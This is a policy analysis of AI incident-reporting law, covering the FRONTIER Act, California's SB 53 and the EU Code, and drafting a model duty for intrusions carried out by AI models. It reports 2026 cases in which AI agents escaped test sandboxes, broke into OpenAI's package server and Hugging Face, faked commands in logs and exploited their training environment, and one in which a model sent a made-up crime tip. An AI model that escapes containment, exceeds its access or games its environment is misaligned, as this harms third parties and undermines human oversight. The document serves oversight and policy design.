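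Fiefia has particular reason to object, because the July text of the FRONTIER Act, if enacted, would prevent Utah from enforcing the reporting duty in a bill he plans to bring back in the coming session. His original bill would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a Utah office within 15 days. It died in the state Senate after the White House told the majority leader there that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

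Critics worry most that a company could defeat the FRONTIER Act's federal duties in court and still keep its protection from state law. The bill would require companies to publish safety frameworks and risk assessments, which a developer might challenge as compelled speech under the First Amendment. American courts usually strike down only the unlawful part of a statute, and nothing in the bill makes its preemption of state law depend on the federal duties remaining in force.

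This is a drafting flaw, but it poses less danger to incident reports than to the public documents. Confidential reporting to a regulator is a more familiar legal duty, and courts might well uphold it even if they rejected the publication requirements. In that case, states would lose their transparency rules, but Commerce would still receive incident reports. Congress could remove most of the risk by providing that state laws take effect again if a court blocks the federal duty that replaced them.

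Even without a lawsuit, there would be a gap in reporting requirements. The preemption would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while Commerce would have up to 180 days to create the reporting system. Until the system existed, states could not enforce their reporting duties and developers might have no federal office to report to. One of the bill's supporters, quoted by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready.

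There is also a permanent gap, because the federal reporting duty applies only to frontier models, while the preemption protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model. If a model below the computing threshold broke into a company, the FRONTIER Act would not require its developer to report the breach, and a state could not require it either. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if more efficient training made smaller models dangerous.

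The industry argues that companies need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said on the same panel as Fiefia that inconsistent state requirements could weigh most heavily on smaller businesses. That concern is reasonable for AI laws in general but less persuasive for frontier incident reporting, because sending similar reports to a few offices would cost a frontier developer little. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure covers state AI laws as a whole and depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

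Uniformity has some value after an incident, because engineers trying to contain a model should not have to work out four definitions and four deadlines. But a common form and a shared portal would solve much of that problem without preventing states from asking for more.

Trahan moved towards the critics' position after the midterm elections. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised bill that would set a minimum standard and let states keep laws that are more protective. Politico reported that the revision would also expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

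A minimum standard would create a dispute over who decides whether a state law is more protective, as noted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). SB 53 has a longer deadline and narrower triggers than the July FRONTIER Act, but it protects whistleblowers, which the July bill doesn't. A court might reach a different result if it compared the laws as a whole rather than provision by provision. California's proposed 48-hour deadline would be easier to defend as an improvement.

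### Whether SB 53 could serve as the national standard

A federal law that displaces state laws has to be adequate on its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in November 2025, before any of the known intrusions, that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as such a law. ARI called SB 53 a good first step but found four things missing.

SB 53 holds companies to their published commitments, but ARI pointed out a gap in verification, since enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law also lacks minimum standards, so a company could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing. It provides no emergency powers and does not require a company that identifies a catastrophic risk to reduce it.

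The remaining objection, about keeping the law up to date, is the most relevant to incident reporting. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a bad definition fairly easily, but Congress may take years to make even a change that everyone supports. ARI therefore wanted a federal agency to be able to change which models and developers the law covers and which incidents they must report. Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened this argument, because they showed that California's definition did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, within seven months of the definition taking effect.

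The July FRONTIER Act addresses most of these objections by providing for audits, minimum requirements for safety frameworks and emergency orders. But it fixes the four kinds of critical safety incident in the statute and does not let the Under Secretary add more. Moran's bill is better on this point because it would let Commerce add new events by regulation. If Congress adopts the FRONTIER Act's preemption, it should include that power too, or the next unforeseen kind of incident could go unreported until Congress acts.

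In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI called the bill an improvement on the June draft but opposed its preemption and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers. The second complaint is slightly overstated, because the bill lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, and that would include a developer's employees. But the bill does not protect an employee who reports an incident and is then fired.

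### The White House's unpublished framework

The administration's system began with an executive order on 2 June. The order asked some AI companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The framework implementing the order is voluntary and secret.

Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people who spoke to Axios. They said that, besides lacking a process for public incident reports, the framework left unclear who in the government would review the models and how companies should approach it. One source said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know a covered model when they were making one.

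An informal definition may work for a planned release, when both sides want to talk, but it would work badly after a break-in. The company would then have reason to decide that the framework does not apply, especially to a model it never planned to release.

In their letter asking Trump to publish the framework, ARI (2026) and its allies gave reasons beyond incident reporting. They argued that if only the largest companies knew the rules, those companies would gain an advantage over smaller and open-source developers. They also wanted Congress to see the framework while it was writing its own. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security. Those parts would seldom include when and how to report an incident, since companies can't follow a procedure they haven't seen.

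### The September accord

The White House added a second set of voluntary commitments on 29 September, when AI executives signed its Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

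These measures could help a company find an intrusion. A safety team with enough authority might have stopped OpenAI's tests in June, and an auditor might have asked why the company was not running its monitors on those tests. But hiring an auditor does not oblige a company to tell the government, the victim or the public what the auditor finds. The January standards could add a promise to disclose those findings.

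Even then, no reporting statute would back it. If a company publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the promise as deceptive, but it would first have to find out about the incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would have to send its assessment to the government at the same time as the developer. Unless another law required a report, a company could meet both of the accord's December commitments and still not disclose its next break-in.

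## What a reporting duty for model-driven intrusions would need to cover

A law on model-driven intrusions could borrow most of its provisions from existing rules and bills. California already puts the duty to report on developers, and the EU's Code of Practice has a workable sequence of reports. But none of the AI laws or bills would require a developer whose model breaks into a company to tell that company.

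| Choice | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly death, injury or mass harm (the three state laws) | Listed events, with or without harm (LawAI, Moran's bill) |
| Who reports | The organisation that suffers the incident (CIRCIA) | The developer (state laws, EU, both House bills) |
| Internal-only models | Covered only through a link to a released model (the safest reading of the EU's AI Act) | Covered (state laws, FRONTIER Act) |
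| Near misses | Mostly voluntary (Frontier Model Forum) | Mandatory (LawAI and, in part, Moran's bill) |
| Start of the clock | When the developer determines that an incident occurred (New York) | When it has a reasonable suspicion (EU Code of Practice) |
| Stages | One short report (California) | A first report, updates and a final analysis (EU Code of Practice) |
| Recipients | One office | Also other governments and exposed companies (Arnold and Llerena) |
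| Notice to the victim | Left to the developer (all of them) | Required (none of them) |
| Logs | Left to the developer (California) | Kept for two years (CIRCIA) or five (LawAI) |
| Use of a report against the company | Allowed (California, FRONTIER Act) | Mostly barred (CIRCIA, Moran's bill) |

### What should trigger a report

The trigger for reporting matters most, because the other provisions have no effect if a company can decide that no reportable incident occurred. A law can define the trigger by the harm done, by an event that engineers can see in their logs, or by the developer's judgement that an incident is serious.

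A harm test keeps the number of reports low, but it works poorly for intrusions because a developer often can't tell how much damage its model did at another company.

A judgement test can cover incidents that nobody foresaw, but it lets the company judge whether its own incidents must be reported. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two run by the SEC. OpenAI said it did not consider any of this a breach, and it may be right, but no regulator had the records to check.

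Vague rules also make evasion easier. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited unclear rules about which safety documents they had to hand over. The companies denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers, and argued that the problems were unrelated to safety. One later recalled its cars for the same defects that investigators had raised.

An event test, such as unauthorised access to another party's system, is easier to apply and enforce, but companies will look for exceptions. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. The equivalent loophole for AI is an exemption for tests designed to elicit bad behaviour, which California's law and Moran's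 bill both contain in some form. A safer exemption would apply only if the owner of the accessed system had agreed to the test.

Arnold and Llerena want reports to cover the events most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. That is a good guide for an agency drawing up a list of reportable events, but it is too vague for an engineer deciding whether to file a report. They also want the agency to be able to revise the list, partly because people will learn little from some events once those events are well understood. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give similar advice about thresholds in general, which they think governments should be able to adjust or replace.

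An event test based on access would leave out some disturbing behaviour. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, an opinion newsletter, describes a test in July in which an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website. The model used a public form, so it did not break into anything. Such cases may deserve their own rule, but adding them to a duty on intrusions would blur the access test, which is the duty's best feature.

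### Who reports, and on which models

The developer should have the main duty to report because it has the model's records. Experience with medical products suggests that such a duty on manufacturers at least produces many reports. According to one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, device makers file 90 per cent of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law requires them to.

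The duty should also bind anyone who builds or runs a test, since Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute were closer to some of the 2026 incidents than the developers were. One joint report could satisfy everyone's duty. Businesses that use released agents may hold the only logs when an agent goes wrong, but a duty on all of them would cover a large part of the economy. It would be more practical to start with developers and testers and let everyone else report voluntarily.

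The duty has to cover internal-only models, or it would miss the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena think the gap between internal and public models may grow. Reports would then contain commercially sensitive facts about unreleased products, which is a reason to keep the reports confidential rather than to exempt the models.

### Near misses and the risk of too many reports

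Near misses are useful because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1 per cent did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI is similar, a regulator that demanded a full report on every near miss would soon receive more reports than it could read.

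The periodic summaries that Arnold and Llerena suggest would suit escapes that affected nobody else, and would give governments the information without punishing companies for finding problems. An intrusion into another organisation would still need a separate, prompt report.

A summary would be more useful if it also gave the number of test runs, because fifty escapes in a thousand runs would be much more worrying than fifty in a hundred million. The newsletter AI Central complains that nobody reports how often AI systems work without incident, so the public can't judge how rare the failures are. It goes too far in using this to play down the incidents, but it is right about the missing figure.

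Someone still has to decide which reports need attention. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others lists the sorting of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. An agency with no staff to read the summaries would gain little from receiving less material.

### When the clock starts

As the July case showed, the law has to specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. If the period starts only when senior managers reach a conclusion, a company can delay a report by not telling them. Starting it at any engineer's first suspicion creates a different problem, because lawyers may discourage engineers from writing their suspicions down. A reasonable compromise would be to start it when anyone responsible for security, testing or monitoring knows facts that would make a competent colleague suspect a reportable event.

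OpenAI's own reforms could help define those facts. The company's technical report says it is developing rules on which model behaviours staff must escalate, based on severity. Its examples include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing other companies' security controls. A regulator could adopt a similar list so that each company didn't decide for itself what to report.

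The deadline has to run from discovery, but the report should also give the date of the event, or slow detection will stay hidden. For example, Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. AI Central calls this a two-month gap, counting from the event in July.

Wei and Heim think staged reports may suit severe AI incidents, since a short first notice lets officials decide whether they need to respond. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures roughly followed this sequence, and the company later corrected errors in its first statement. Early reports will often contain errors, so penalties should apply only to knowingly false reports and failures to correct mistakes.

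### Recipients and victims

The US Coast Guard's National Response Center shows how a shared portal could spare companies from filing duplicate reports. Companies report pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea to a single contact point, and the centre passes each report to the right agency.

California's law, as the Legislature passed it, already lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of compliance with the state's, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The federal rule need not require that any report go to California. Companies could therefore avoid a second filing without federal preemption of state law, but California would not receive incident reports unless the federal office shared them. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting the sharing of what states learn about internal models, because federal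 officials may need that information.

Voluntary sharing between companies is narrower. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In November 2025, it was unclear how members were using the agreement. An agreement among developers also does nothing for victims outside the group.

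Victims need a direct warning. A developer holding the agents' transcripts could have helped Hugging Face work out much sooner whether the intruder had reached its customers' or partners' data. The warning should go to a named security contact, with a copy to the national cyber agency, because the Australian government's experience shows what can happen to an email in a public mailbox. It should also be private at first, so that the victim can fix the weakness before anyone publicizes it. Some early warnings will be false alarms, but replacing a few passwords unnecessarily does far less harm than leaving an intruder's access open.

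### Keeping the evidence

Investigators can reconstruct an intrusion only from the records that were kept. On 5 July OpenAI followed good practice by preserving the storage of its compromised package server before rebuilding it, but other records of the agents' activity were lost.

A duty to preserve logs should begin at the first reasonable suspicion, before any report is filed. The logs also need to be kept where the agents can't alter them, given the faked commands that METR found. Storing everything would be expensive and would keep strangers' credentials on file for years, so the duty could cover only the tests and systems involved in an incident, with access limited to investigators.

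### What a useful report contains

Arnold and Llerena set out the questions a good report would answer. Some come from Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, who wanted to know how impressive or worrying the July incident was. Others are about how prepared the company was and what it planned to do next. The table shows the main questions as they apply to the July break-in, and which ones a developer could answer immediately.

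| Question | What the answer turned out to be | Available for a first notice? |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was it to escape the sandbox? | Agents exploited flaws that the software's maker hadn't known about | In part |
| What were the model's instructions and incentives? | To solve hacking challenges, many of them impossible | The instructions, yes |
| Which safeguards were off? | Classifiers and some refusals; automated monitors weren't running | Yes |
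| How long did detection take? | Eleven days from the agents' return to the internet | Roughly |
| How hard was it to stop? | OpenAI blocked the test within a day or so but was still shutting down related models on 29 July | No |
| Were there earlier signs? | Yes, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | Only if teams had shared their records |
| Who has been told? | Hugging Face, on 20 July | Yes |
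| When and how will testing resume? | OpenAI kept ExploitGym off and did not automatically clear lower-risk hacking tests | Yes |

The developer chose the instructions and safeguards, so its first report should cover them. Incentives take longer to explain because they include what the model learned in training. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, which is the kind of detail a final report should include.

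A reporting duty should cover the decision to resume testing, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests within two days of the compromise on 5 July. If it had been required to tell a regulator beforehand what it had changed and why that was enough, somebody senior might have asked whether the agents had another way out.

AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* objects that the remedies politicians and companies proposed in September, including incident reporting, don't address how developers build sandboxes or run hacking tests. That is true of reports that give only a date and a summary, but if reports also had to describe how the model was contained, regulators could at least see which designs keep failing.

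### Whether a duty would make companies say less

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, worries that regulation could discourage voluntary reporting. In the worst case, he says in Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, companies would hide vulnerabilities for fear that a report would "automatically trigger punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns".

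Events after July give this some support. OpenAI published more than the law clearly required, and a Senate investigation and a lawsuit from California followed. A general counsel at another developer could reasonably conclude that staying silent is less risky.

Laseter objects to punishing companies for what they report, but a law can require reports without punishing companies for what they contain. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a purely voluntary system, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than companies that don't. A duty on every developer would remove much of that disadvantage. Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, draws a comparison with product recalls, where companies often know about defects that customers and regulators can't see. Recalls work when companies have incentives to disclose a defect and face credible consequences if they fail to act.

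There is some evidence that reporting duties can improve behaviour. Kesari found that when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by about 10 per cent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. The study did not measure how frank the companies' reports were, so it only partly answers Laseter.

A harder problem is that a company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger with risk assessments: if only an assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to do fewer or worse ones. A safe harbour would not fix this, because it only protects companies that have found something to report. The law would also need to require companies to detect incidents, as LawAI proposes, at least for tests that run with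 safeguards switched off.

The safe harbour should be narrower than the one in Moran's bill. It need only stop the government from using a prompt and honest report to penalise the company for the intrusion. Immunity for the intrusion itself would let a reckless developer escape responsibility just by reporting it.

Aviation has the best-known model for encouraging people to report mistakes. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, and removes the names from reports. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. According to Wei and Heim, the system also succeeded partly because the FAA involved the industry early in its design.

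American railways copied the aviation system with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where competition discourages sharing and there are few labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes. Reports would also be hard to anonymise. There are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report on an incident like the July break-in would conceal very little.

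The NASA model fits individual employees better. An engineer who saw agents using a message board in May, and thought managers were ignoring it, could have told an agency with no power to fine anyone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation might take NASA's role, but it would have to convince engineers that it would not pass their names to the developers whose cooperation it needs. In November California's advisers also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters, which matters because an outside firm built or ran many of the tests that went wrong. A confidential channel would supplement a company's duty to report but could not replace it.

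### Reports that reveal weaknesses

Wei and Heim note that sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning, but that sharing information about security flaws carries risks. A report on a model-driven intrusion contains both kinds of information, and an office that collected reports of every developer's security failures would be an attractive target for hackers.

Officials need to know which software had a flaw and whether its maker has been told, but they rarely need working attack code. The AI developer can keep that code under the preservation duty and show it to investigators if they ask. The office could then warn other users of the software at once and publish an account of the incident after the maker has fixed the flaw.

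Confidential reports should still identify the sender to the regulator, because officials can't follow up otherwise. Most existing reporting duties on companies work this way, with reports that are public or confidential but not anonymous. Keeping reports secret permanently would also waste much of their value, because other developers would repeat mistakes they had never heard of.

### A short model duty

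A duty based on these choices might read as follows. The 48-hour deadline comes from California's recommendations, and the two years of record-keeping come from CIRCIA. The 60-day limit is a stricter version of the one in the EU's Code.

1. **Urgent events.** A frontier developer, or anyone who builds or runs a test of a frontier model, must report to a single federal office within 48 hours if a model enters another party's system or account without permission and nobody meant it to. The same applies if a model gains administrator control of the organisation's own systems outside the limits of the test. It makes no difference whether the model has been released.
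2. **Other escapes.** If a model leaves its sandbox, or tries and fails to do any of these things, the organisation must check within three days whether it went further. It must include the event in a quarterly summary that also gives the number of runs.
3. **Clock.** Time runs from when anyone responsible for security, testing or monitoring knows facts that would make a competent colleague suspect the event.
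4. **Victims.** The organisation must privately warn the owner of the system or account within 24 hours of identifying them, and copy in the national cyber agency.
5. **Follow-up.** The first notice may be brief. Updates are due every two weeks and an analysis of causes within 60 days.
6. **Records.** The organisation must keep the relevant logs for two years, including the model's written reasoning, where the model can't alter them.
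7. **Detection.** The organisation must monitor tests that run with reduced safeguards. If the office asks about an intrusion of unknown origin, the organisation must search its records within two days.
8. **Protection.** The government may not use a prompt and honest report to penalise the organisation for the intrusion, but may use it to prevent harm. Penalties apply to late, missing or knowingly false reports.
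9. **Consent.** No report is necessary for access that the system's owner agreed to, within the agreed limits.

The wording "nobody meant it to" is more careful than "nobody told it to". In Anthropic's worst case, the name of the model's fictional target matched a real company's web address, so Anthropic could have argued that the instructions directed the model there.

### The model duty on the July dates

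| Date | What the company knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI knew that agents were using its package server to reach other machines | No urgent report, but OpenAI must save its logs and check by 30 June whether the agents went further |
| 5 July | OpenAI knew that someone had gained administrator control of the server, with agents the likely cause | OpenAI reports to the federal office by 7 July |
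| 13 July | Hugging Face had stopped an intruder; OpenAI knew nothing of it | No report due from OpenAI; Hugging Face may report voluntarily |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that the intruder was an AI agent, but not whose | If Hugging Face tells the office, the office can ask every developer to search its records |
| 20 July | OpenAI knew that its models were probably responsible | OpenAI warns Hugging Face by 21 July and reports to the office by 22 July |

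The check after 27 June could have made the biggest difference. Agents had created administrator accounts on the package server the day before, and anyone who listed the server's accounts would probably have noticed them. If OpenAI had found them by 30 June, its report would have been due by 2 July, six days before the agents got back onto the internet. A similar check in late May, when a team saw forbidden internet access, might have uncovered the use of strangers' Hugging Face accounts.

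The report on the 5 July compromise would have been due just over four hours before the agents reached the internet again. OpenAI's responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC that day, so the deadline would have been 19:50 on 7 July. A regulator could have done little in the four hours that remained, though having to explain the plan to resume testing might have persuaded OpenAI to wait.

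OpenAI had nothing to report on 13 July because it had detected nothing, a problem the monitoring requirement would address. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, that is, by 10 July. A report would then have been due by 12 July, and the break-in might not have happened if OpenAI had stopped the test when the alert came.

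The search request could have helped after 16 July. If the office had sent it the next day, OpenAI would have had to answer by 19 July, a day before it made the connection. Such a search can be quick. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's package server sometime before 20 July. If it had the name on the 16th and included it in a report, the office might have needed to question only one company. OpenAI could then have stopped its tests before agents took over its research cluster on the 19th.

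By 20 July the duty would have changed little for Hugging Face, because OpenAI told the company that day. It would also have guaranteed that a federal office was told, and that the owners of the other accounts and systems the agents had used were warned within a day of OpenAI identifying them.

### A harmless escape and an authorised test

If an agent left its sandbox, opened a public web page and did nothing else, the model duty would require no urgent report and no warning to the site's owner. The developer would have three days to check that the agent had stopped there, and would then add the episode to its quarterly total. The check is worthwhile even for such a small event because the July break-in began in much the same way. The first outside page that the agents reached on 8 July was a public list of software bugs.

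If the agent had instead logged in to the site with a password it found online, it would have accessed someone's account without permission. The developer would then have 48 hours to report it and would have to warn the account's owner, even if the agent only read a file. Developers will find this strict, but the owner needs to change the password whether or not the agent did any damage.

Suppose a bank hires a security firm to test its defences, and the firm uses a frontier model to break in. Because the bank has agreed, neither the firm nor the model's developer has to report anything, even if the agent gains full control of the bank's network and crashes a server. If the agent follows a connection into the payroll supplier's systems, the exclusion no longer applies, because the bank can't consent on the supplier's behalf. The security firm would have to warn the supplier and report to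 the office, and would probably have the only complete logs. The developer would also have to report if it knew about the intrusion, but one joint report would be enough.

The same reasoning applies to a developer's tests on its own machines. OpenAI's consent covered the ExploitGym targets but not its package server.
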